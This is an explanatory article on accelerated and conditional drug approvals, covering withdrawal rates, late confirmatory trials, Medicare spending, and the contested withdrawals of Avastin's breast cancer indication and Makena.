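# Conditional and time-limited drug approvals and how rarely they are withdrawn

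## What a conditional or time-limited drug approval is

A conditional or time-limited drug approval lets a company sell a medicine before proving that it helps patients. The company must then provide that proof, or the approval has an end date, or both. The United States has had a formal route for such approvals since 1992 and the European Union since 2006, and Japan and Australia grant approvals with fixed terms. A separate American permission, the emergency use authorization (EUA), lets companies supply unapproved products, or approved products for unapproved uses, while an official emergency declaration is in force.

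Under all of these systems, patients with a grave disease and few treatments get promising drugs earlier, sometimes by years, but some of them get a drug that turns out not to work. This trade-off is much better if the drugs that don't work leave the market, so the rules for ending an approval matter about as much as the rules for granting it.

### Ordinary approval

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when the company has substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled trials that it works, and enough information to conclude it is safe for the uses on its label.

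A drug's approved uses are called its indications. An indication names a disease, and often a group of patients and a point in their treatment, such as lung cancer with a certain mutation after chemotherapy has failed. One drug can have many indications, and a regulator can remove one while the drug stays on sale for the rest. Vandetanib, a thyroid cancer drug, lost its European indication for patients without a particular mutation but kept the one for patients with it. Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*, point out that regulators may struggle to control a use they have removed if treatment guidelines still recommend it and pharmacies still stock the drug.

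An ordinary approval has no end date, and ending one against the maker's will takes a while. FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, in October 2021. UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* (2026) reports that the agency proposed to withdraw the approval in April 2026, citing severe and sometimes fatal liver injuries and undisclosed changes to how patients in the main trial were assessed. Amgen, which now owns the drug, disputes this in a 104-page reply. FDA must offer Amgen a public hearing, and if the agency then withdraws the approval, the company can go to court. The amended 1938 drug act, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938) text, does, however, let the health secretary suspend an approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health.

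### Clinical benefit and surrogate endpoints

An ordinary approval normally rests on clinical benefit, an effect on how patients feel, function or survive. Measuring that benefit can take years. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, used in place of clinical benefit because researchers expect it to predict that benefit.

Cancer is the standard example. Suppose a company gives a new drug to 100 people with advanced lung cancer, and scans over some months show that tumours have shrunk by a preset amount in 48 of them. Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so a small trial, perhaps with no comparison group, can show that the drug shrinks them. It is harder to show that the drug helps people live longer. All 100 would have lived for some time anyway, so the company has to compare them with similar patients on existing treatment and wait until enough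 people in both groups have died. A drug that shrinks tumours may not extend survival, because the tumours may grow back quickly or the drug may damage the lungs and kill some of the patients whose tumours it shrank.

BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC* gives a response rate of 48.2% for ifinatamab deruxtecan in an aggressive lung cancer. FDA had earlier paused the drug's late-stage programme for about a month over deaths from lung disease. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application after the agency judged the data insufficient for an early approval. Choudhury's *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* reports that they had withdrawn an application for a sister drug the year before, after it failed to extend patients' lives in a late-stage trial.

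Delay in tumour growth is also measured by scans, and it too can leave open whether patients live longer. Patients on ivonescimab plus chemotherapy went a median of 6.8 months before their cancer worsened, against 4.4 months on chemotherapy alone (IBTimes UK, *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk*, 2026). The trial did not show a statistically significant gain in survival, and FDA refused the drug in November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, describes the refusal as a setback to Summit's first chance at an American approval.

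Some surrogates deserve far more trust than others. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, gives fever as an example of a useless one, because a drug that lowers the temperature of a patient with an infection may do nothing to the infection. Blood pressure is one of the most trusted. Many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes, so FDA accepts it for ordinary approval. Other surrogates looked promising but proved unreliable. Doctors had good reason to think that raising HDL cholesterol or suppressing extra heartbeats would help the heart, but drugs that did so failed to bring the expected benefit. A surrogate has to predict how the patient's outcome changes when a drug changes the marker, and a correlation between the marker and the disease isn't enough to show that.

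### The HIV crisis and the 1992 rules

Accelerated approval came out of the AIDS epidemic. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for an American institute that assesses the value of drugs, describes patients with a fatal disease waiting for treatments held up by the trial standards of the Kefauver Act, the 1962 law that first made companies prove that their drugs work. The biotechnology trade group BIO says in *The Need for the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2022) that people with HIV drove the change because they would accept some uncertainty in exchange for earlier treatment. BIO's members gain from fast approvals, but its account fits with the others. FDA developed the approach in the late 1980s and wrote it into regulations in December 1992, and Congress put it into statute in 1997 (Raver, Valentine and colleagues, *FDA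 Issues Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*, 2025).

The rule covers drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. FDA can approve one because it improves a surrogate endpoint, provided that the improvement is "reasonably likely" to mean a real benefit for patients. The agency can also rely on an early clinical measure other than survival or irreversible harm. The company must still show, with substantial evidence from proper trials, that the drug affects the surrogate, but it may leave open whether that effect helps the patient.

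"Reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold. FDA calls it a matter of judgment that depends on how well scientists understand the disease and on the evidence connecting the marker to the outcome. The strongest evidence is that, with other treatments, bigger changes in the marker went with bigger improvements in patients. Proof that the drug is active in the body is not enough on its own. Competent people will therefore disagree about what qualifies. Three members of an FDA advisory committee resigned after the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm by this route in 2021.

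For HIV drugs, FDA first treated a 24-week fall in the amount of virus in the blood as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit, and gave accelerated approvals based on it. Companies then confirmed the benefit by showing that the suppression lasted 48 weeks. The evidence for this surrogate is now strong enough that a short-term effect on it can support an ordinary approval. Surrogates can also lose their standing. FDA leaves a marker out of its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* if a drug received accelerated approval based on it and later trials failed to show the expected benefit.

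Under the 1992 rules, a company that receives an accelerated approval must complete a confirmatory trial, with due diligence, to show that the expected clinical benefit is real. The trial usually measures clinical benefit directly, though not always in the same patients. Once a drug is on sale, people can get it without joining a study, which may make recruitment difficult, so cancer companies often test the drug at an earlier stage of the same cancer. In the 1992 rules, FDA assumed that the trial would usually be under way at approval, but Congress did not give it the power to require this until 2022. If the trial succeeds, FDA releases the company from the requirement and the approval becomes an ordinary one.

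### Three rules for ending an early approval

If the trial fails, or never finishes, what happens next depends on which ending rule the system uses.

| Ending rule | Where it applies | Who must act | Who must prove what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval continues until someone ends it | US accelerated approval | FDA, or the company by asking for withdrawal | FDA must establish a legal ground, such as a failed confirmatory trial | The drug stays on sale |
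| The approval ends on a date unless someone renews it | EU conditional marketing authorization; fixed-term approvals in Japan and Australia | The company, to keep the approval alive | The company must supply the evidence for a further term or an ordinary approval | The approval lapses |
| The permission ends with the emergency | US emergency use authorization | The US health secretary, by ending the declaration | Nobody need prove that the product failed | The declaration stands, and so does the permission |

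Accelerated approval follows the first of these rules. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, sets no expiry date. The health secretary, in practice FDA, "may withdraw" approval if the company did not pursue the required study with due diligence, the study failed to verify the benefit, other evidence indicates that the drug has not been shown to be safe or effective, or the company spread false or misleading promotional material.

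FDA may withdraw the approval after a failed trial, but it doesn't have to, and the approval stays in place unless the agency acts. To withdraw it, FDA must notify the company and explain why, offer a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a delegate, consider a written appeal, take and answer public comments, and consult an advisory committee if the company asks and no committee has yet considered the matter. The older procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011) required a hearing before any withdrawal. The burden of proof is lighter than the procedural requirements, since FDA has to show only that the required study failed to verify the benefit, not that the drug is useless. Many companies may prefer to give up an indication quietly once the agency raises the matter.

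A conditional marketing authorization (CMA) in the European Union lasts one year. The holder must complete further studies, known as specific obligations, by set dates and report on them annually. The authorization can be renewed for another year if the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. If the company doesn't apply for renewal, the authorization expires without the regulator having to make a case against it. Japan and Australia also set a time limit at approval, and the company must submit further evidence before it runs out.

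An approval with an end date can still last for many years, because regulators can renew it repeatedly. Ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had held its conditional authorization for ten years when Maksimova and colleagues wrote in June 2024, and regulators were still discussing whether to renew it. If regulators always renew an approval, it works much like one with no end date, except for the annual report.

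The emergency rule looks like a time limit, but it is in one respect the weakest of these rules because it depends on how long the emergency lasts, not on how well the product works. An authorization stays in force until an official decides that the emergency is over, unless FDA revokes it earlier, for instance because the product no longer meets the criteria. A product that works badly can therefore remain in use throughout the emergency if FDA doesn't revoke its authorization, while even a product that works well needs an ordinary approval to stay in use afterward.

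### Withdrawal, lapse and conversion

An approval's early status can end in three ways, and statistics that lump them together mislead. The approval is withdrawn when the regulator decides to end it or the company asks the regulator to. It lapses, without any such decision, when its term runs out and nobody renews it. It is converted when the regulator accepts the required evidence and the approval becomes an ordinary one. Until one of these happens, the approval is pending, and it is also overdue if the deadline for the confirmatory evidence has passed.

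The difference between withdrawing an approval and letting it expire is not always clear. European regulators revoked the authorization of olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, which is plainly a withdrawal. For belantamab mafodotin, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, they decided not to renew the authorization and let it expire, so a count of formal withdrawals would miss it.

### How to read a low withdrawal rate

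A low withdrawal rate can mean that a regulator chose its drugs well or that it rarely enforces its conditions. Suppose a regulator grants 100 early approvals and later withdraws ten, a rate of 10%. In one case, 85 drugs pass their confirmatory trials, ten fail and are off the market within a year, and five have trials running on schedule. In another, 40 pass, 30 fail but only ten of those leave the market, and the remaining 30 have overdue trials.

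A withdrawal rate of zero would not be desirable. If every early approval later proved correct, the regulator would probably be requiring so much evidence at the start that patients gained little time. Stricter initial review also lowers the rate, since a drug that FDA declines to approve, such as ifinatamab deruxtecan, never needs withdrawing.

The better figure is the share of drugs with failed trials that then lost the indication, which is all of them in the first of the two worlds and a third in the second. Even this figure needs careful interpretation, because a trial can find no benefit if the drug doesn't work, if the trial was too small, or if it enrolled the wrong patients. Ivonescimab missed its survival target in the trial that FDA reviewed but met it in a separate trial in China. A regulator that keeps a drug on sale after one failed trial isn't necessarily being lax, but it should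 explain what other evidence would settle the question.

Overdue trials matter too, because a drug can't fail a trial that never reports results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 had converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. They also cite a federal inspector's finding in 2022 that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. The overdue group probably contains more than its share of drugs that don't work, because a company expecting good results has reason to hurry, while a company expecting bad ones can keep selling the drug in the meantime. That is an inference about incentives, and delays can have innocent causes, above all the difficulty of finding enough patients with a rare disease. A US health department spokesperson told KFF Health News, for *The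 Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, that delay in a post-approval study should not count as evidence of an unresolved problem with the product, and she is right about any single drug.

The time from a trial's failure to a drug's removal is easily confused with the drug's time on the market. Olaratumab lost its European authorization in under three years and belantamab mafodotin in under four, while regulators restricted vandetanib only after eleven. Those figures run from the first approval, so they include both the wait for evidence and the response to it. A long total could point to a badly run trial, if most of the time was spent waiting for evidence, or to a regulator reluctant to act, if most of it came after the result. Telling these apart requires the date of the trial's result as well as the date the indication left the label.

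## FDA accelerated approval in numbers: confirmed, withdrawn and still pending

FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between December 1992 and December 2021. By the end of 2021 it had converted 139 to ordinary approvals, 32 had been withdrawn and 107 were pending. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), all employees of the drug company Amgen, published these counts in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. They worked from FDA's public lists, so the totals are probably sound, and Amgen's interest matters more for their conclusion. They argued, a few months before Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, that the programme was working well and that lawmakers shouldn't change it over a few outliers.

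Approvals are counted separately for each indication, so a drug with accelerated approval for several indications appears several times. The totals don't show the large differences between decades. In the table, "resolved" approvals have either been converted to full approval or withdrawn.

| Approved in | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending at end of 2021 | Withdrawn, share of all | Withdrawn, share of resolved |
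|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 20% | 21% |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 8% | 22% |

The last decade has the lowest share of approvals withdrawn, but only because 102 of its 167 approvals had no outcome yet. Among the resolved ones, about as many ended in withdrawal as in the decade before. Drugs for infectious diseases made up 65% of approvals in the first decade, while cancer drugs made up 83% in the last.

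Beakes-Read and colleagues also report that withdrawals have become much faster. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 10.4 years for drugs approved in the first decade, 9.7 years in the second and 3.5 years in the third, which they call a significant improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, because FDA did begin to press companies harder. But drugs approved in 2012 or later had at most ten years to be withdrawn by the end of 2021, so the slowest withdrawals among them are missing from the median. The fall in conversion times, from 3.9 years in the first decade to 2.3 in the third, has the same problem, though in that case they do warn that the number will change.

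### Conditions other than cancer

One way around this problem is to look only at approvals old enough to have had a fair chance of being converted or withdrawn. Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022), in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, followed 57 indications that FDA approved between June 1992 and May 2018, 23 of them for HIV drugs. They followed these until January 2022, so even the most recent had more than three and a half years. Their estimate of the time to conversion includes the unconverted approvals, counting each as having lasted at least as long as it had so far. The median was 53 months, or nearly four and a half years, compared with the 3.2 years that Beakes-Read and colleagues found for all drugs by counting only those that had converted.

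FDA converted 43 of the 57 (75%) to regular approval. Four ended in withdrawal, three of them at the maker's request for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Confirmatory trials failed to verify a benefit for eight indications, but only one of these lost its approval as a result. That indication was a type of drug-resistant infection treated with the antibiotic combination dalfopristin/quinupristin, and FDA withdrew it 136 months (more than eleven years) after approving it.

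The one-in-eight figure overstates the problem. FDA converted three of the other seven indications to regular approval because further trials had shown that the drugs worked. It also converted rifapentine, a tuberculosis drug whose trial had failed to show it was better than an existing treatment, because it judged the two equivalent. That leaves four indications with a failed or abandoned trial and nothing to offset it. One ended, and the other three were still pending in January 2022: midodrine for low blood pressure on standing, mafenide for burn wounds, and Makena for preventing preterm birth. These numbers are too small for a meaningful rate, but they show that a failed trial often led to no action for years.

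Midodrine's confirmatory trial stopped after enrolling 67 patients, and the drug's original maker took the brand off the market for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. Generic versions remain on sale, and the requirement to prove a benefit still applies. Any one generic manufacturer seems to have little reason to pay for a trial that would help all its competitors equally.

### Cancer, and a worked example

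In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) examined 167 cancer indications approved from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn (24 of them in the last five years) and 34 were still pending. Withdrawals made up 19% of all the approvals and 23% of those resolved.

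*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Li, 2026) covers a more recent and narrower group, the 161 cancer indications that FDA had approved by 31 August 2025 based on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. FDA had converted 71 of them to regular approval, 67 were pending and 23 had been withdrawn. The withdrawal rate was therefore about 14% of all 161 indications, or 24% of the 94 that were no longer pending.

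The 23 withdrawals are 14% of all 161 approvals and 24% of the 94 resolved ones. The final withdrawal rate will be 14% only if all 67 pending drugs convert to regular approval, which is unlikely. It will be 24% if the pending drugs are withdrawn at the same rate as the resolved ones. As a rough check, 18 of the 67 had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trial without converting. If all 18 were withdrawn and the other 49 converted, the final rate would be 41 out of 161, or 25%.

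Even 24% may be too low, because conversions tend to happen sooner than withdrawals. In the cohort of Tibau and colleagues, the median time to conversion was 3.1 years and the median time to withdrawal 3.8. In that of Du and colleagues, the averages were 3.8 and 5.0 years. If FDA granted 100 approvals in one year, and 75 converted after three years and 25 were withdrawn after five, a count after four years would show 75 conversions, 25 pending approvals and a withdrawal rate of zero, whichever denominator was used. A year later the rate would be 25%, although neither the drugs nor the regulator had changed. A real programme mixes approvals of every age, and if the number of new approvals grows, as it did in cancer from 2017 to 2020, the recent ones lower the rate.

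China is an extreme case, with only two withdrawals among the 105 conditional approvals its regulator has granted for cancer on single-arm trials, most of them since 2020. The rate is only 2% mostly because 78 of the 105 are still pending. Companies also often seek approval in China after a drug has already been shown to work elsewhere, which would keep the rate low even in an older programme.

Some of the failures were foreseeable. In the single-arm trials behind American approvals that later converted to regular approval, the median share of patients whose tumours shrank was 38%, compared with 24% for approvals that were later withdrawn. Tibau and colleagues scored each original trial on a scale of clinical benefit that European cancer doctors use. Indications with low scores had more than four times the odds of withdrawal. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 1.5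 to 14), and two-thirds of the scored trials got a low score, including many for drugs whose approvals FDA later converted. The results still suggest that a regulator could watch some approvals more closely from the start.

Conversion to full approval also doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to help people live longer. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 34 of 102 converted cancer indications. Most of the others were converted on the basis of measures such as delayed tumour growth. That may be reasonable in some diseases, as patients can live for many years and switch treatments along the way.

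### How many trials miss their deadlines

Three groups measured the lateness of confirmatory trials at around the same time and got very different answers, even though FDA sets a date for each trial when it grants the approval.

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) covers 177 required trials for 140 indications approved from January 2012 to July 2021. The FDA had allowed a median of 3.5 years for them. By 15 September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. Companies had met 27 of the late requirements, typically a year after the deadline. Another three had ended with the withdrawal of the indication, and 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

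Outside cancer, 15 of 16 trials were late, compared with 39 of 84 in cancer. This comparison is less informative than it looks because 14 of the 16 non-cancer trials were for blood diseases, and one drug can have several required trials. Other fields had almost no trials in the count because their deadlines were later. For example, FDA had given drugs for genetic diseases a median of 8.7 years to meet theirs.

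The inspector general of the US health department reported in September 2022 that 35 of 104 approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials, or about a third, were past their original completion dates. The report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, left out trials that had finished late. Deshmukh and colleagues included them, which explains part of the gap between a third and a half. They also excluded trials that weren't due yet, which made up many of the inspector general's 104.

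Beakes-Read and colleagues found three "delinquent" approvals among the 107 pending at the end of 2021. They set aside 77 of the 107 because the drugs had been on sale for less than 3.2 years, the median time to conversion. But a quarter of the trials that Deshmukh and colleagues studied were due within 1.8 years, so some of those 77 could already have been overdue. Of the remaining 30, three were delinquent, five had failed or unworkable trials and 22 were "on time", 12 of them only because FDA had agreed to a later date.

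Two approvals from 2002–2011 still counted as on time at the end of 2021, at least ten years after they were granted, because their trials were judged against revised deadlines. There are often decent reasons for a new date: the pandemic accounted for three of the twelve revisions, and in four cancer trials patients' disease was worsening more slowly than expected, so the data took longer to accumulate. These reasons matter when judging whether a company has been negligent, but the original date is the right one for measuring how long patients and doctors have waited for an answer. FDA doesn't routinely publish the revised dates, and the Amgen employees themselves recommended that it should, along with its reasons.

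In the cohort of Du and colleagues, one cancer indication took 17.6 years to convert to regular approval. Two approvals from the programme's first decade were still pending at the end of 2021, after at least twenty years. FDA approved pralatrexate, a drug for a rare lymphoma, in 2009. When the agency raised the delay with its cancer advisers, the company did not expect the confirmatory trial to finish until about 2030.

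### Why the trials run late

The most common explanation is that enrolment falls once patients can get the drug without risking being assigned to a trial's comparison group. Drug companies that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed largely welcomed the rule that trials should be under way before approval, because it lets them recruit before patients have that option. Two of the 23 withdrawals that Du and colleagues analysed happened because the company could not find enough patients.

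Starting the confirmatory trial before approval seems to have a large effect on timing. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer indications took a median of 2.8 years to convert to full approval if the trial was already running at approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. The companion study of withdrawn indications found a similar gap in time to withdrawal, 3.8 years against 7.3. Companies that start their trials early may also be richer, better organised or more confident in their drugs, so an early start probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But a late start is one of the few causes of delay that a regulator can act on before granting approval. Since the 2022 reform, the FDA has generally expected enrolment to have begun and a realistic completion date to be set by the time of approval, and companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

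A better drug can also arrive while a trial is running. Doctors can then no longer ethically give the comparison group the old one, and the company may have to redesign or abandon the study. Beakes-Read and colleagues attribute the delay in three of their five stalled approvals to this or to recruitment problems. In all three, FDA said there were other ways to confirm the benefit, which effectively restarted the wait for confirmation.

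Small companies may not have the money to start a confirmatory trial before approval. Stealth BioTherapeutics received accelerated approval in September 2025 for Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive only on approval. If FDA strictly applied the rule that the trial must be running first, the drug might never reach those patients.

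Companies can earn large sums from a drug before its confirmatory trial is finished, which raises the question of what they gain by finishing it. In *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022) added up what Medicare and Medicaid spent on drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. By the end of 2020, the programmes had spent $11.1 billion on 22 drugs before FDA converted them to regular approval, and another $5.8 billion on 15 drugs that FDA had not converted. Three of those 15 had brought in at least $1 billion each. Insurers occasionally refuse to pay on these terms. After FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, Medicare said it would cover drugs of that type only if patients' results were collected as further evidence. This broke with precedent and set off a fierce debate.

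However, there is some evidence that companies have a strong financial reason to finish their confirmatory trials. Median public spending per drug rose from $35 million a year before conversion to $199 million a year after it. But drugs usually sell more as they age, and 17 of the 22 converted drugs had also gained additional indications, compared with three of the 16 unconverted ones, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from conversion itself.

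Tibau and colleagues found that indications whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival converted to regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest. This would be expected if companies that anticipate bad results take their time, but it could also be because a trial of a very effective drug needs fewer patients and less time to produce a clear result. Either way, a long delay is a reason for doctors and patients to expect less of a drug.

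### Required studies outside accelerated approval

FDA also orders studies after ordinary approvals, often to check safety. Hilzenrath (2026) analysed FDA data for KFF Health News in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* and found that hundreds of these studies were also behind schedule.

His main example is Tavneos, a drug that FDA is now trying to take off the market. Some of the agency's experts opposed approving it in 2021, partly because the company had provided limited safety data. FDA approved it anyway and required a study of 300 patients, in part to find out whether the drug damaged the liver. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile, FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused in patients taking it in ordinary care. The study wasn't a confirmatory trial in the sense used for accelerated approval,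 so it doesn't belong in the statistics above, but it also fell behind after the drug was approved.

RAPS's *Study*, a news item from a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports a much more favorable result. Studies were complete for nearly nine in ten drugs that had required or promised studies at approval. Both findings can be true, because FDA regulates so many drugs and devices that even a minority of late studies can still number in the hundreds, and a study that finishes years late counts as complete. Tavneos would be among the drugs whose studies were incomplete.

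### What early access gained, and what it cost

The case for the programme is that it gets drugs to patients sooner. Merck credits accelerated approval with getting Keytruda, its widely used cancer immunotherapy, to patients about three years earlier than the ordinary route would have. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

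*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gain in practice. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. They used medical records from about 280 American cancer clinics to compare patients who started a new drug during its accelerated approval with patients who received existing treatments in the same period or up to five years earlier. They adjusted for age, stage of disease and similar differences. Patients on the new drug lived significantly longer for 15 of the 23 indications, and there was no significant difference for the other eight. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimated gain was 50,848 years of life among 118,107 patients.

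This kind of comparison can make a drug look better than it is. Cancer care improves over time, so patients treated earlier may do worse for reasons unrelated to the drug, and doctors may pick healthier patients for a new treatment in ways that records don't capture. The results show some sign of this. Four of the 23 indications had ended in withdrawal, yet by this method three of those four had significantly delayed the disease, extended survival or both. Perhaps the randomized trials missed a real benefit. To and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they suggest that regulators look beyond randomized evidence for rare conditions. It seems at least as likely that the method shows benefits the drugs don't have.

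In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) used clinical trial results instead and also examined costs. They studied 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. Using insurance claims, they estimated how many people on Medicare, the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, started each drug before FDA converted it to regular approval, before it was withdrawn or before the end of 2020. They then applied the survival differences from the trials to those patients and compared each drug's price with the price of the treatment it replaced.

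They estimated that 178,708 patients gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. The figures from To and colleagues also work out at about five months. The two groups roughly agree despite having different methods and interests, but they studied different sets of drugs and patients, so some of the agreement may be luck.

The gains were unevenly distributed, however. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the years gained, while 41 of the 90 indications produced none. Almost half of the patients (48%) took a drug for an indication in which trials found that it did not extend survival, and 17% took one for an indication that was later withdrawn.

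Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion for this, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. US health economists commonly treat $100,000 to $150,000 as the limit of good value. The figure was about $26,000 for melanoma, well below that limit, and $4.5 million for breast cancer, where 31,245 patients gained a total of 1,648 years of life at a cost of $7.4 billion.

Some of this model's assumptions make the programme look worse. If a drug had no survival data, Naci and colleagues assumed that it added no years of life. If it had only a single-arm trial, they assumed that it replaced no other treatment, which makes it look more expensive. Varying these assumptions didn't change the overall results much. The model also measures only survival, so it leaves out other benefits, such as relieving pain or sparing patients a harsher treatment.

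The three breast cancer indications that extended survival spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval before FDA converted them to regular approval or they ended, compared with 36 months for those that didn't extend survival. More people therefore took the drugs that didn't lengthen their lives, while their benefit was still officially unconfirmed. When Naci and colleagues reran their model with early access capped at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell by about a third, to roughly $179,000.

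## Avastin and Makena: two withdrawals the makers fought

When a confirmatory trial fails, a company usually gives up the indication once FDA makes clear that it wants the indication withdrawn. Genentech refused to do this for its cancer drug Avastin, as did the owners of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Both used their right to a public hearing and lost. Avastin's breast cancer indication ended 11 months after FDA proposed to withdraw it, and Makena's approval ended after 30 months. Both drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. A third company later fought for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug that lost its approval in February 2024, but by then Congress had dropped the requirement for a hearing.

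### The procedure before 2023

When FDA proposed accelerated approval in 1992, it argued that it also needed a fast way to remove these drugs. Otherwise, it reasoned, the danger of keeping very sick patients on ineffective or unsafe drugs would outweigh the gains from early access. Celia Witten, the FDA official who ran the Makena hearing, describes the resulting procedure in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023).

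1. The head of FDA's drug centre, the part of the agency that reviews and approves drugs, sends the company a notice. It proposes withdrawal, gives the legal grounds and offers a hearing.
2. The company has 15 days to ask for the hearing, and another 30 to submit the data it will rely on.
3. FDA grants the hearing and appoints an official to preside over it.
4. The drug centre and the company argue their cases in public before a committee of outside experts, who can question both sides and then vote.
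5. The commissioner, who heads the whole agency, decides. The committee's vote is only advice.

The approval stayed in force throughout this procedure. The company had to meet deadlines, but FDA had none for granting the hearing, holding it or reaching a decision. Even a company that expected to lose therefore had a reason to ask for a hearing, because it could keep selling the drug until the process ended.

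The commissioner also had to judge between a company and the agency's own staff. FDA tried to make this fairer by separating the staff who argued for withdrawal from the officials who decided, although its rules didn't require this in Avastin's case. For Makena, the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside because she had worked on the matter earlier, and FDA's chief scientist took over her role in the case.

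FDA may leave an approval in place even after a failed trial, so both hearings also had to address whether the drug should stay on sale while the company ran another trial. Genentech and Covis Pharma, Makena's last owner, both asked for this, which was probably the best outcome either could realistically hope for.

### Avastin and its follow-up trials

Avastin (bevacizumab) cuts off the blood supply that tumours need to grow. FDA first approved it in February 2004, for colorectal cancer. On 22 February 2008 the agency gave it accelerated approval for use with paclitaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug, in women starting their first chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body). The approval covered only women whose tumours did not have high levels of a growth protein called HER2.

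The approval rested on the E2100 trial, in which adding Avastin to paclitaxel held tumours back for longer but didn't significantly extend survival. FDA required Genentech to confirm the benefit with two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON1. Both were already running, so they weren't delayed as some confirmatory trials are. Genentech submitted the results on 16 November 2009, less than two years after the approval.

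In both trials Avastin again delayed tumour growth, though by less than in E2100, and again didn't help the women live significantly longer. The dispute was about whether a shorter delay was worth the risks, which included holes in the stomach or bowel, wounds that failed to heal, and severe or fatal bleeding. FDA's cancer advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the indication. On 16 December 2010, 13 months after receiving the results, the drug centre formally proposed to withdraw it.

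FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab; Hearing* (2011), the notice of the hearing, describes how the agency narrowed the dispute. FDA told both sides to write a joint statement of the facts they agreed on. They agreed that the drug's label described its risks accurately and that the trials had found nothing to change that description, so they didn't need to argue about safety data. They couldn't agree on how to word the questions for the hearing, so FDA wrote those itself.

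Genentech also wanted to discuss how FDA had treated other breast cancer drugs and other accelerated approvals. FDA refused, saying that a mistake about another drug would be no reason to repeat the mistake with Avastin, and that a single hearing couldn't examine the circumstances of every other case. This was practical, but it also excluded a reasonable complaint, because some drugs stayed on sale for years after their confirmatory trials failed.

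### Genentech's argument and the commissioner's decision

Genentech mainly argued that the confirmatory trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, hadn't tested the approved treatment. FDA had approved Avastin with paclitaxel, but the trials combined it with other chemotherapy drugs. The company offered to run a new trial with paclitaxel and asked FDA to keep the indication until the results came in.

The argument has some force, since a drug could work better with one partner drug than with another. But Genentech itself had proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 as the confirmatory trials, and FDA had agreed because both the company and the agency expected the results to be relevant to the paclitaxel combination. If FDA had accepted the argument after the trials failed, a company could run its confirmatory trials on a slightly different treatment, count them if they succeeded and dismiss them if they didn't.

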